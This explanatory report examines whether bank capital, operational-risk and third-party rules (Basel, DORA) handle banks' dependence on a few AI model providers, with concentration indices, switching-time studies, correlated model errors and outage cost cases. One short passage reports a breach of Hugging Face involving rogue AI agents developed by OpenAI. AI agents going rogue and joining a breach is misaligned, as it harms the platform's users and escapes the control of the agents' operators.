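# Can bank capital and operational risk rules absorb risks from frontier AI vendors?

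## Bank capital, operational risk and the companies that supply AI models

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, mainly the money shareholders paid in and the profits the bank has kept. Regulators require a minimum amount of it because losses come out of the owners' funds before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Since a 2004 international agreement, the rules have covered operational risk (roughly, the risk of loss from failed systems, fraud, mistakes and outside events) as well as bad loans and falling markets. Banks have begun to run a growing part of their work on AI models made by a handful of outside companies. These companies are called model providers, and their main products are foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models on which many other products run. How well the rules can deal with a bank's reliance on these companies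 depends first on what regulators designed the rules to do.

### What capital does

Bank capital is the owners' money that helps pay for the bank's assets, not cash kept in a vault. For example, a bank might have €100 of loans and bonds, paid for with €93 from depositors and other lenders and €7 from its owners. If borrowers default and the bank loses €1, its assets fall to €99. It still owes €93, so the owners' part shrinks to €6, and depositors are safe until total losses exceed €7.

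The capital ratio is this cushion divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a measure of how risky its activities are. A safe government bond may add nothing to that total, and an ordinary company loan may add its full value. If the miniature bank's risk-weighted assets are €50, its ratio is 7/50, or 14%. After the €1 loss, the ratio falls to 6/50, or 12%.

The standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose agreements national authorities write into their own rules. The standards have three "pillars". Pillar 1 sets minimum requirements using formulas that apply to every bank. A bank must hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, plus a 2.5% buffer that it can draw on only if it restricts dividends and bonuses. Under Pillar 2, a supervisor examines an individual bank and asks it for extra capital against risks that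 the formulas miss. Pillar 3 requires a bank to publish information so that investors can judge it. A bank's reliance on an AI company could therefore raise its minimum requirement, if the formulas capture that reliance, lead a supervisor to ask for more capital, or be disclosed without any effect on required capital.

Operational risk enters the capital ratio through the denominator. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, a bank calculates its operational risk capital requirement in euros, using a formula based mainly on the bank's size, and multiplies the result by 12.5 to get risk-weighted assets. The multiplier is 1 divided by 8%, so a requirement of €100m becomes €1.25bn of risk-weighted assets, 8% of which is €100m.

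The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) describes the aggregate capital ratios of euro area banks as high. Its foreword also says that heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers amplifies operational risk. A bank can have plenty of capital and still have a fragile supply of AI.

### What counts as operational risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, such as exposure to fines, penalties, punitive damages and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

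Basel's definition of operational risk is wide enough to cover much of what can go wrong with an outside AI model, and its list of loss types includes vendor disputes and model errors. But the definition excludes reputational losses, so it may cover only part of an incident. If an AI assistant gives thousands of customers bad information about their loans, the refunds and the regulator's fine are operational losses, but the losses from customers who read about it and move their deposits elsewhere are reputational.

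The definition of operational risk also excludes strategic risk. If a bank builds its services around one model provider, and that provider then doubles its prices or falls behind its rivals, the bank loses money because of a business decision, not because a process or system failed. On a plain reading of the definition, none of that loss counts as operational risk, even though it results directly from the bank's dependence on the provider.

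### How a model reaches a bank

Banks get foundation models in three main ways. A bank can sign a contract with the maker, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and send requests directly to its service. It can rent the model through a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which all sell access to other makers' models alongside their own. Or the model can come inside software the bank bought for another purpose, such as a call-centre system whose vendor sends each conversation to an outside model.

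The route determines whom the bank has a contract with. On the direct route, the model provider is a third party, the bank's own supplier. With a software company in between, the model provider is a fourth party, a supplier to the supplier, and the bank may have no agreement with it. In *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, McKenzie (2026) argues that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and have no real insight into. US examiners have been asking about the same thing. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that examiners had asked banks, among other things, whether vendors' subcontractors meet the bank's own security standards and whether the bank can shut an AI system down if it has to.

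A bank can also run on its own machines an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its maker publishes for others to download and use. An outage at the maker then does not affect the bank, though the bank still relies on a model that someone else trained.

Older kinds of AI create much less of this dependence. Most of the 13 banks in ECB workshops on credit scoring and fraud detection relied on models they had built in-house, typically hosted by cloud companies. Generative AI, which writes text and code, often comes from a few large providers and depends heavily on the cloud, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*. Machado added that it is built on general-purpose models that users cannot fully inspect. So the sudden loss of a foundation model would probably disrupt many banks' coding, document and customer-service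 tools but leave their credit scoring intact.

### How widely banks use AI, and whose

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the survey's 196 respondents use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The respondents include insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and the regulators caution that changes in who answered limit comparison between years. Generative AI makes up 56% of the systems firms reported. Operations and IT is the largest area of use, with about 31%.

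Outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems at the UK financial firms surveyed, but 53% of the ones that firms rate as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the share of all systems rated highly material fell from 16% in 2024 to 7%, although their absolute number rose. The number of highly material systems from outside suppliers must therefore have grown by more than half (53/35 is about 1.5) among the firms surveyed, though some of that growth may come from the change in respondents. "Outside suppliers" also covers every kind of software vendor, so the 53% does not measure reliance on model providers alone.

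Firms know third-party AI less well than their own. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for AI they had developed themselves, and that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts.

Of the 105 firms that completed the full version of the survey, 80% have deployed AI agents, mostly with caution. These systems carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions. DIGIT reports that 46% have agents that can execute actions within predefined rules, and only 2% have broadly autonomous ones. No more than 9% use agents for sensitive work such as making payments or executing trades, or plan to in the coming year.

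More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, according to Machado. He said they increasingly deploy it, especially generative AI, in three main areas: IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support.

For the question of which providers lead, the best source is a worldwide survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from April. It separates traditional financial institutions from fintechs (younger, technology-based firms). About 144 traditional institutions answered the questions on models and clouds:

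| Company | Use its models | Use its cloud |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64% | – |
| Google | 47% | 19% |
| Anthropic | 24% | – |
| Microsoft | 24% | 43% |
| Meta | 20% | – |
| DeepSeek | 10% | – |
| Amazon | 9% | 29% |

Institutions could name several companies, so the columns do not add up to 100%. The figures count users, not how much work each institution does with a model. The Cambridge researchers expected the ranking to change within months of the survey. The overlap between the columns is likely to last longer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell both models and the computing that models run on, so a bank that adds a second model from a different maker may still be using the same cloud. DIGIT reported that the three largest providers account for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships in the UK.

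Banks that use the same AI provider are all exposed to its problems, whatever each of them uses the model for. ECB research made this point in November, as EconoTimes reported in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

### Four ways a provider can hurt a bank

1. The service stops. A fault in the provider's data centre silences a bank's customer chat for an afternoon.
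2. The provider withdraws or changes the model. It retires the version on which a bank tuned its contract checks, and the replacement misses clauses that the old one caught.
3. The model misbehaves. An assistant that is working normally quotes customers the wrong charge for repaying a mortgage early.
4. Someone compromises the provider. Intruders get into its systems and copy the customer documents that the bank sent there.

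An outage is obvious within minutes. A withdrawal often comes with notice, but it can also result from a court order, a government ban or a bankruptcy, which the provider has little control over. Model behaviour failure, the harm from what a working model says or does, is the hardest to notice, because a model can repeat the same error to customers for months while every technical indicator looks healthy. It also becomes more serious as banks let models act, because an employee might catch a wrong answer, but a wrong payment has already gone out by the time anyone notices it. Vendors are ahead of their customers in automation. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 17 of the 60 vendors that specialise in finance (28%) offered products that run with no human in the loop, while only 2% of UK firms have deployed broadly autonomous agents.

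At least one AI company has already been compromised. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) mentions a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which rogue agents developed by OpenAI took part. It also mentions a hack on South Korean banks in which, according to the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker likely used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Korean case is a different kind of risk because the attacker used AI as a tool, and a bank with no AI supplier could also have been a victim.

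### Three meanings of "absorb"

Absorbing the risks from AI vendors can mean paying for losses, keeping services running or preventing failures. Supervisors mostly use "absorb" to mean paying for losses. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a briefing for euro-area finance ministers, calls for sufficient buffers to absorb potential losses, and says separately that banks must remain both financially and operationally resilient.

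Paying for losses is the only one of the three that capital does directly. Ordinary profits absorb small losses first, and insurance or compensation from the provider may cover part of a large one. How much the bank must cover itself depends on who is responsible for an AI failure, and opinion on that is split. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 38% of regulators place the main responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors.

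To keep a service running when a model fails, a bank needs a backup model or staff who can do the work by hand, and a plan it has tested. A capital requirement governs how a bank funds itself and does not require it to buy anything, so a bank could meet a very high requirement and still have no second supplier when the first one fails. Separate rules on continuity require a bank to set an impact tolerance, the longest or worst disruption of an important service that it will accept, and to show that it can stay within it.

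Prevention depends partly on the provider's engineering and security and partly on the bank, which can test a model before relying on it, as model risk guidance recommends. In the UK and the EU, financial authorities can also directly oversee some suppliers once they have been designated as critical third parties. Capital requirements can help with prevention only by giving a bank a reason to fix a fragile arrangement, and they do that only if fixing it lowers the requirement.

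The limits of capital therefore matter more for some kinds of harm than others. Wrong mortgage charges mostly cost customers money, which the bank can refund, so capital (or a year's profits) is a reasonable answer. An afternoon's payments outage may cost the bank very little in compensation, but it stops customers paying their rent, and more capital would not restore the service sooner. If several banks rely on the same provider, each may have ample capital for its own loss while customers of all of them wait for the same service to come back.

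## Mapping and measuring a bank's dependence on a few model providers

Before a bank can judge how it would cope if an AI company failed, it has to know which of its services would stop. Its contracts will not show this where the model provider is a fourth party, meaning a supplier to one of the bank's own suppliers. Banks usually map these dependencies by listing their suppliers, tracing each one to the model and cloud it relies on, marking the important services that depend on them, and estimating how quickly each one could be replaced.

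### The rules on mapping

The international standard is the Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (December 2025). Nine of its twelve principles are for banks. The board should set a strategy for managers to carry out. The bank should then assess the risk of using a supplier, check the supplier, sign a contract, bring the supplier in, monitor it, prepare for disruption and plan how to leave. The other three principles are for supervisors, who should examine how each bank manages its suppliers, look for suppliers that many banks share, and work with their counterparts in other sectors and countries.

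The Basel Committee's principles are for large international banks and are not specific to AI. They warn that a bank whose staff lack experience may struggle to evaluate new technology from a supplier. They are not directly binding, because the Committee's decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee, 2025).

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms in the EU to keep a register of their suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT). The European Union's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022) also requires them to assess concentration risk before they sign a contract that supports a critical or important function. DORA lets EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly, but according to its preamble, this oversight does not replace each firm's duty to manage its own supplier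 risk.

### The four steps

The Basel principles expect a bank to keep a complete and current register of all its supplier arrangements. Each entry should record details such as how critical the arrangement is, how easily the bank could replace the service, whether it has a backup provider, whether the supplier receives confidential information, and where the data sits. DORA requires a similar register. According to A&O Shearman's *Implementing Regulation on Standard Templates for the Register of Information* (2024), it must cover every contract for ICT services, and firms must keep it at company, sub-group and group level. A banking group can then see when two of its subsidiaries have bought from the same vendor.

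A register of contracts can leave out the makers of open-weight models, because a bank that runs such a model itself may have no service arrangement with the maker.

The Basel Committee uses "nth party" for any company further down a supplier's supply chain, and "key nth party" for one that is essential to delivering a critical service. Banks should include key nth parties in their registers. In the EU, under Implementing Regulation 2024/2956, which sets the templates for DORA's register, a firm ranks each supplier in a chain. The direct supplier always has rank 1, and subcontractors have higher numbers. If a software vendor sells a bank a customer chat service that sends each question to provider A's model, and provider A runs on a rented cloud, then the vendor has rank 1, provider A rank 2 and the cloud company rank 3.

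Firms must report this extra supply-chain detail only where the service supports a critical or important function, according to the EU authorities' report on the templates, as reproduced on regalert.today.

The Basel principles define a service as critical if its failure could significantly impair the bank's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. AI makes this definition harder to apply because one model often does many small jobs. Losing the tool that writes up phone calls would be a nuisance, but losing it on the same morning as the tools that draft letters and search the product manuals could stop a call centre. Under the principles, if several non-critical services could fail together and cause severe harm, the bank should treat the arrangements behind them with the same care as critical ones.

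Measuring dependence includes judging how quickly the bank could replace each supplier. A replacement can be another model behind the same product, a different product, or staff who do the work by hand. The Basel principles list several ways to reduce concentration, including using a backup supplier, combining the supplier's service with the bank's own machines, keeping the ability to bring the work back in-house, and having one provider serve the bank from several regions. Serving from several regions helps if a data centre burns down, but not if the provider withdraws the model, because every region would lose it on the same day.

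The example bank is an invented bank with ten important services that use AI. It buys each from a different supplier. Its finished map looks like this, and all the figures are illustrative:

| Service | Model provider | Cloud | Time to move to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | A | 1 | 2 months |
| Phone call notes | A | 1 | 2 weeks |
| Mortgage document checks | A | 1 | 6 months |
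| Repair of failed payments | A | 1 | 2 months |
| Fraud alert summaries | A | 1 | 2 weeks |
| Money-laundering case reports | A | 1 | 2 months |
| Complaint replies | B | 1 | 2 weeks |
| Company loan contract review | B | 1 | 6 months |
| Account-opening checks | B | 1 | 2 months |
| Sanctions alert review | C | 2 | 2 months |

### Putting a number on concentration

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of each firm's squared share. The index is 1 if one supplier has everything, and 0.10 (ten times 0.1²) if ten suppliers have a tenth each. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, which is easier to picture.

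| Layer of the example bank's map | Services on each company | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct suppliers | 1 each, from ten companies | 0.10 | 10 |
| Model providers | 6, 3 and 1 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Clouds | 9 and 1 | 0.82 | 1.2 |

At the top layer, the bank is as diversified as a buyer of ten services can be, with a sum of squared shares of 0.1. The sum rises to 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 at the model layer and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 at the cloud layer. A risk report that covered only direct suppliers would find no concentration problem.

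The cloud layer also affects which remedies look worthwhile. Suppose the bank moves two services from provider A to provider B. The model provider index falls from 0.46 to 0.42, but the cloud index stays at 0.82 because the bank reaches both A and B through the same cloud. If the bank moves the two services to provider C instead, the model provider index falls to 0.34 and the cloud index to 0.58.

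The figures above weight every service equally, and different weights would change the result. If the bank decides that customer chat matters as much as five ordinary services, provider A's share rises from 6 in 10 to 10 in 14, and the index for model providers rises from 0.46 to 0.56. Weighting by spending would probably measure dependence poorly, since a cheap subscription can support a service that the bank cannot do without. Neither the Basel principles nor Article 29 of DORA prescribes an index or sets a threshold, so two banks with identical suppliers can report different levels of concentration.

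Basel also covers the example bank's problem more directly than DORA does. Its definition of concentration includes indirect dependence through nth parties, and one of its examples, several suppliers that all depend on the same key nth party, describes the bank's position exactly. DORA's Article 29 has firms consider whether a contract would tie them to a provider that is hard to substitute, or would add to several contracts with the same provider or closely connected ones. On a narrow reading, the example bank passes the multiple-contracts test because its ten contracts are with ten unconnected companies. The bank must assess its reliance on provider A under the article's separate subcontracting provisions, which require firms to weigh the risks of subcontractors and consider whether long or complex chains would impair their ability to monitor the work. A conscientious bank will identify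 the dependence this way, but one that treats the article as a form to fill in may miss it.

### Why the large exposures limit does not help

Banks already face a hard cap on concentration, but it applies to what others owe them. Under Basel's large exposures framework, in force since 2019, a bank's exposure to one counterparty, or a group of connected ones, may not normally exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital (the best-quality part of its capital). Exposure here means what the bank could lose if the counterparty defaulted, so it includes loans, bonds, derivatives, guarantees and part of any undrawn credit line.

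A bank that buys a service usually owes the supplier money. If provider A went bankrupt tomorrow, the example bank would lose at most any fees it had paid in advance. Its exposure under the framework is close to zero, even though six of its ten services would stop.

The limit does apply when a bank lends to an AI company. Loans to provider A and holdings of its bonds both count towards the 25%. Banks may also have to treat two borrowers as one if one depends on the other, for example by earning at least half its revenue from it. A bank that lends to provider A and to a data-centre company that relies on A's rent might therefore have to add the two loans together. But the framework considers only dependence between borrowers. The bank's own dependence on provider A adds nothing to the total, even though A's collapse would cause the loan loss and the service failure at the same time.

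Lawmakers could write a similar cap for services, such as a rule that no provider may support more than half of a bank's important ones. The EU decided against strict limits "at this stage", reasoning in the recital that accompanies Article 29 that rigid caps might hinder business and restrain contractual freedom. A cap could also push banks from the best model to a worse one. And a bank could easily comply without becoming safer. To meet a limit of one half, the example bank would only have to move one service from A to B, and nine of its ten services would still run on the same cloud.

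### What a switch costs in time

A share-based index does not measure how long a bank would take to replace each supplier. The best large-scale evidence on how long a change of model takes comes from open-source software. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved a program off a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. In a sample of the late changes that two people checked by hand, 40% were repairs to something in use, and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage.

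The work of replacing a model varied widely with how the program used it. Programs that only send a model written instructions (prompts) needed a median of 6 new lines of code. Programs with agents or tools needed 63, and programs that search a collection of documents needed 155. Programs using fine-tuned models, which a company has trained further on its own examples, needed 693, because the extra training does not carry over to the replacement. The replacement times in the example bank's map follow the same order, from two weeks for the simplest services to six months for the two that rely on a fine-tuned model.

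These figures for hobby programmers cannot be applied directly to banks. A bank has staff whose job is to read retirement notices, but it also has more to do before it can change models. Hudson (2026), writing from Commonwealth Bank of Australia in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, says that a model must pass supplier and cyber-security checks, due diligence on its provider, and agreements on data handling before a bank can even test it on internal work. Many models are available only from providers with which the bank has no existing relationship, Hudson adds. If a provider fails and the bank has no approved alternative, the time to replace it includes all of these steps. A bank that has already approved a second provider has done much of this work in advance, but its Herfindahl index stays the same if it sends that provider no traffic.

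A detailed account of a commercial switch comes from Verint, a company whose question-answering system helps call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model that was nearing retirement. Eleven models had passed the company's internal vetting:

- Two from OpenAI dropped out because they could not reliably produce the output format that the product needed.
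- Three others dropped out because the team could not be confident that they answered better than the old model.
- One was too slow.

Only one of the five that remained was available in every region Verint serves, and it could not process files. Verint ended up using two models instead of one, with equal or better quality at a lower cost. But Verint kept the old model running throughout as a benchmark, which a bank could not do if its provider disappeared overnight.

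Even moving to a newer model from the same company takes work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the makers of the application Tursio had to rewrite its prompts for GPT-4.1, and prompts of a few lines grew to a page.

Impact tolerances give a bank a better measure of dependence than shares do. Suppose the example bank has decided that its customers can go without chat for at most one day. Moving chat to another model takes two months, about sixty times as long. That gap exists whether provider A supports six of the bank's services or only this one, and the bank can close it only with a fallback prepared beforehand.

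### What a fallback costs in quality

A bank can shorten the gap by automatically sending requests to a second model when the first fails, but the answers may be worse. *CascadeLedger* (2026) tested five ways of dividing requests between small and large models. When the large model became unavailable, the best score on the test tasks fell from 0.72 to 0.66, though the system still answered more than 99% of requests. A bank that monitors only whether its chat is responding would not notice that more of the answers were wrong.

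Fallbacks can also fail under load. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested moving a conversation from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one halfway through. During development, its researchers also tried a Google model as a further fallback, but dropped it because its free tier allowed only 15 requests a minute, too few for a test with 100 simultaneous conversations. A bank would pay for more capacity, but if its main provider went down for everyone, other customers would turn to the same fallback providers at the same time, and a bank that had not reserved capacity might have to wait.

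### Errors that rival models share

A backup provider protects reasonably well against an outage at the main provider, but less well against failures in model behaviour, because rival models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for banks because they would shortlist the accurate models.

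The pattern also appears in legal questions, which are closer to what a bank does with these systems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but the vote did not always pick the right answer.

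Banks may be counting on one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, two of whom work at the US bank Capital One, studied how often two models both accept the same false statement. If each model accepts a share *p* of false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the answer is:

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same false statement 4% of the time. The measured correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those correlations, both models would accept the same false statement 9.8% and 8.2% of the time, so a checker from a different family removes little of the problem. The measured improvement was smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it disappeared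 with a second method of reading the models' verdicts. The verdicts came from the models' internal activity, not their written answers, and all 15 models were open-weight, so the figures may differ for the commercial models that banks mostly buy. On this evidence, a more accurate checker helps more than one from a different company.

Large groups of models can fail together more often than the correlations between pairs suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of the time. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, a rate of 5.2%, though with so few shared failures the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. Chen compares this with a known flaw in the formulas banks once used to price bundles of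 loans, which also relied on pairwise correlations and understated how often many borrowers would default together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the correlation between models' errors to estimate how many independent opinions they provide, a number that a bank can set beside its Herfindahl index. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard statistical formula divides the number of models by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other models, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent opinions. If the example bank's three providers had the same correlation, they would provide 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39), or about 1.7 independent opinions. This figure assumes that the bank uses all three on every question, which it does not.

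This argument has limits. Researchers choose hard test questions, and models tend to give the same wrong answers to them. Many of a bank's errors will come from its own documents and instructions, and would occur with any provider. Diversity also has some value. Chen found that a mixed group of models beats repeated answers from a single model of similar quality.

The philosophy paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that the same people are more likely to be rejected everywhere if all lenders or employers use one algorithm. It gives more weight to the objection that many different algorithms together yield better information than one. This is the objection that matters for a bank, because a second model is useful as a check only if it can be right when the first is wrong.

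### How maps go wrong

Suppose the example bank has an eleventh supplier, whose software stores and sorts customer letters. The bank assessed it years ago as ordinary software. In a routine update, the vendor adds a feature that runs on provider A, summarises each letter and suggests which department should deal with it. The bank has not signed a new contract or approved a new supplier, so nothing prompts anyone to change the register. Within months, staff have stopped reading the letters in full. The bank now has a seventh service on provider A, and its map does not show that provider A receives data from customer letters.

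The rules are weakest when a vendor adds a feature that relies on a new supplier. Under the Basel principles, a bank's register has to include nth parties only if they are key to a critical service, and DORA requires supply-chain detail only for critical or important functions. A letter-sorting tool may have met neither test when the bank classified it. Banks can include contract terms that require vendors to give notice of such changes, as the Basel principles recommend for critical arrangements, but this works only if the vendor regards a new feature as a change of supplier.

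A map can also go out of date when a vendor replaces a model without adding any new feature. Verint replaced its retiring Anthropic model mainly with Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and also used one from Amazon. A customer that had correctly recorded Anthropic as the model provider would then have had a wrong entry, and perhaps new questions about where the model came from. Casey and colleagues write that such replacements have happened roughly every 12 months, so a bank that reviews its register once a year could have wrong entries for most of the year.

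The link between two products may not be public. Kim and colleagues compared a set of models that included one from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models and did not establish why the answers matched. Still, a bank that used one as a backup for the other would have recorded two providers while relying on something very close to one model.

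Silent failures keep mistakes in the map hidden. In Kim's hand-checked sample, 8% of genuine migrations involved a program that had hidden the loss of its model, for example by returning an empty result or an apology. One pet app had identified every animal as a golden retriever. An outage may therefore not reveal every service that depends on a provider, because a program like this keeps producing output, and its owner may not connect the bad results with the provider for weeks.

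Small banks are in the hardest position because they rely on vendors for AI and have little bargaining power to make them disclose what is inside their products. Ni (2026) reported in August, in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, that executives at US community banks want regulators to set standards for the added risk.

Supervisors inherit all of these errors because they look for widely shared providers by combining the banks' own registers. In 2024 the EU authorities tested DORA's registers with almost 1,000 financial firms. CMS's *EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2024) reports that 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, and that half of the rest failed fewer than five. The authorities said this was in line with their expectations, and firms have had time to improve since. Data checks can catch an empty field or a badly formed code, but they can hardly catch a subcontractor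 that the bank has never heard of. If half of the banks that use provider A list only the software vendor in front of it, a supervisor who combines their registers will miss half of the banks that depend on A.

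## Estimating losses from provider outages and withdrawals

If provider A failed, six of the example bank's ten services would stop. The resulting loss is hard to estimate because no bank appears to have published an operational loss from the failure of an AI model provider. The bank would therefore have to base its estimate on related cases, such as a botched IT migration, a faulty security update, cloud outages and an AI model that was unavailable for more than two weeks.

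The method is to split the cost of a case into items, keep those that would apply to the bank, and adjust the quantities to fit it. The usual items are compensation for customers, extra staff, repairs, legal advice and fines, less anything that insurers or the provider pay back. Broadly, Basel's rules count money that a bank pays out or writes off because of the event. They exclude lost income, improvements the bank buys afterwards, and the normal wages of staff who could not work during an outage, since the bank would have paid those anyway.

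### TSB's migration, from the fault to the fine

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, is one of the best-documented cases. It rented its core IT from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, and stayed on the Lloyds platform after the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, while Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, built a new one. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to the new platform, mostly in a single step that it could not undo.

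The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, describes what went wrong. The new platform ran in two data centres at once so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together. In the weeks before the move, SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB agreed without documenting or escalating the decision. After the move, configuration errors in the two data centres caused customers' mobile app and internet banking sessions to fail. Testing both might have caught some of the errors.

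TSB also had little insight into its fourth parties. SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready, citing confirmations from its own critical suppliers. Some of these were statements of good intention and came with caveats. TSB relied on them without verifying that SABIS had examined them critically. A bank that asks its software vendor whether the underlying model provider is dependable may well get similar assurances.

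TSB took until December 2018, about eight months, to return to normal, according to MoneyAge's *TSB fined £48.7m for operational risk management failure*. It paid customers £32.7m in redress. The Financial Conduct Authority then fined it £29.75m and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9m, a total of £48.65m. The Bank of England said the fines would have come to £69.5m without a 30% discount for settling.

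Redress and fines came to £81.35m, or about £16 per customer, and a bank would record both as operational losses. The total excludes TSB's spending on extra staff and repairs, some of which would also count as operational losses, and income lost from any customers who left, which would not. TSB and its supplier, SABIS, had the same parent, so any contribution from SABIS would have come from the same group.

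The fines made up 60% of the £81.35m, but they came in December 2022, more than four years after the migration. A bank that added up its losses a year after an outage could miss the largest item.

### The price of an ordinary outage

Most bank outages end within hours and cost far less than longer ones. In early 2025 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, made nine large banks and building societies list their outages. They reported at least 158 incidents between January 2023 and February 2025, totalling at least 803 hours, according to Financial Institutions News' *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025). That averages about five hours per incident and about eight incidents a year per bank. The accountancy body ICAEW noted that the banks' two most common explanations were problems with third-party providers and planned system changes.

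Barclays supplied the most useful financial figures. Its systems went down from 31 January to 2 February 2025, a period that included payday for many people, and 56% of online payments failed. Barclays expected to pay £5m to £7.5m in compensation for this outage. That could bring its total for all outages to as much as £12.5m, including about £5m for the others.

These are small sums for one of Britain's largest banks, and they are a poor measure of how much trouble customers had. The consumer group Which? explains in *What to do if your banking app goes down* that customers are eligible for compensation only in some cases. It also counted 22 outages at Lloyds Bank and 20 each at Halifax and Bank of Scotland between April 2025 and March 2026. The three brands belong to one group, so some of these outages were probably the same event.

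### What supervisors know about causes

The Basel Committee's *Information and communication technology (ICT) risk management* (2026), published in June, has the broadest official evidence on why bank systems fail. It covers accidental incidents only, and leaves out attacks. Supervisors from 12 jurisdictions described incidents between 2022 and 2024 and named the root causes they saw most often:

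| Root cause | Jurisdictions that named it |
|---|---|
| Poorly controlled changes to systems | 8 |
| Gaps in design, development and testing | 7 |
| Too little capacity or poor performance | 6 |
| Failure of an outside supplier | 6 |

The numbers count jurisdictions rather than incidents, so they don't show what share of outages comes from suppliers. The categories also overlap. In one case, operators at a data-centre company altered the cooling system without following their own procedures. The temperature rose, the company shut down its systems in an emergency, and several major banks lost service. The banks would call this a supplier failure, but it began as a badly controlled change. A faulty update at an AI company would also look like a supplier failure to a bank.

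Changes are also frequent. One bank told the Committee that it had made more than 5 million in 2025 while cutting its failure rate. If only one change in 100,000 caused an incident, the bank would have had more than 50 incidents that year. An AI provider's updates add to these changes, and the bank controls neither their timing nor their testing.

The Committee gives no loss amounts. Supervisors typically require a report when an outage lasts long enough, affects a critical system or exposes data. The criteria the Committee lists do not explicitly include cost, so even a large body of incident reports may contain little about financial losses.

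In several of the case studies, recovery took longer than planned because the backup arrangements did not work. One bank could not reverse a failed migration, and elsewhere a mechanism for rerouting traffic did not function as intended. A loss estimate that assumes the fallback will start on time is probably too low.

### When one supplier fails for everyone

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update with 21 input fields when its software expected 20, according to the Actuarial Review. The computers crashed, then crashed again each time they restarted. The disruption lasted for days.

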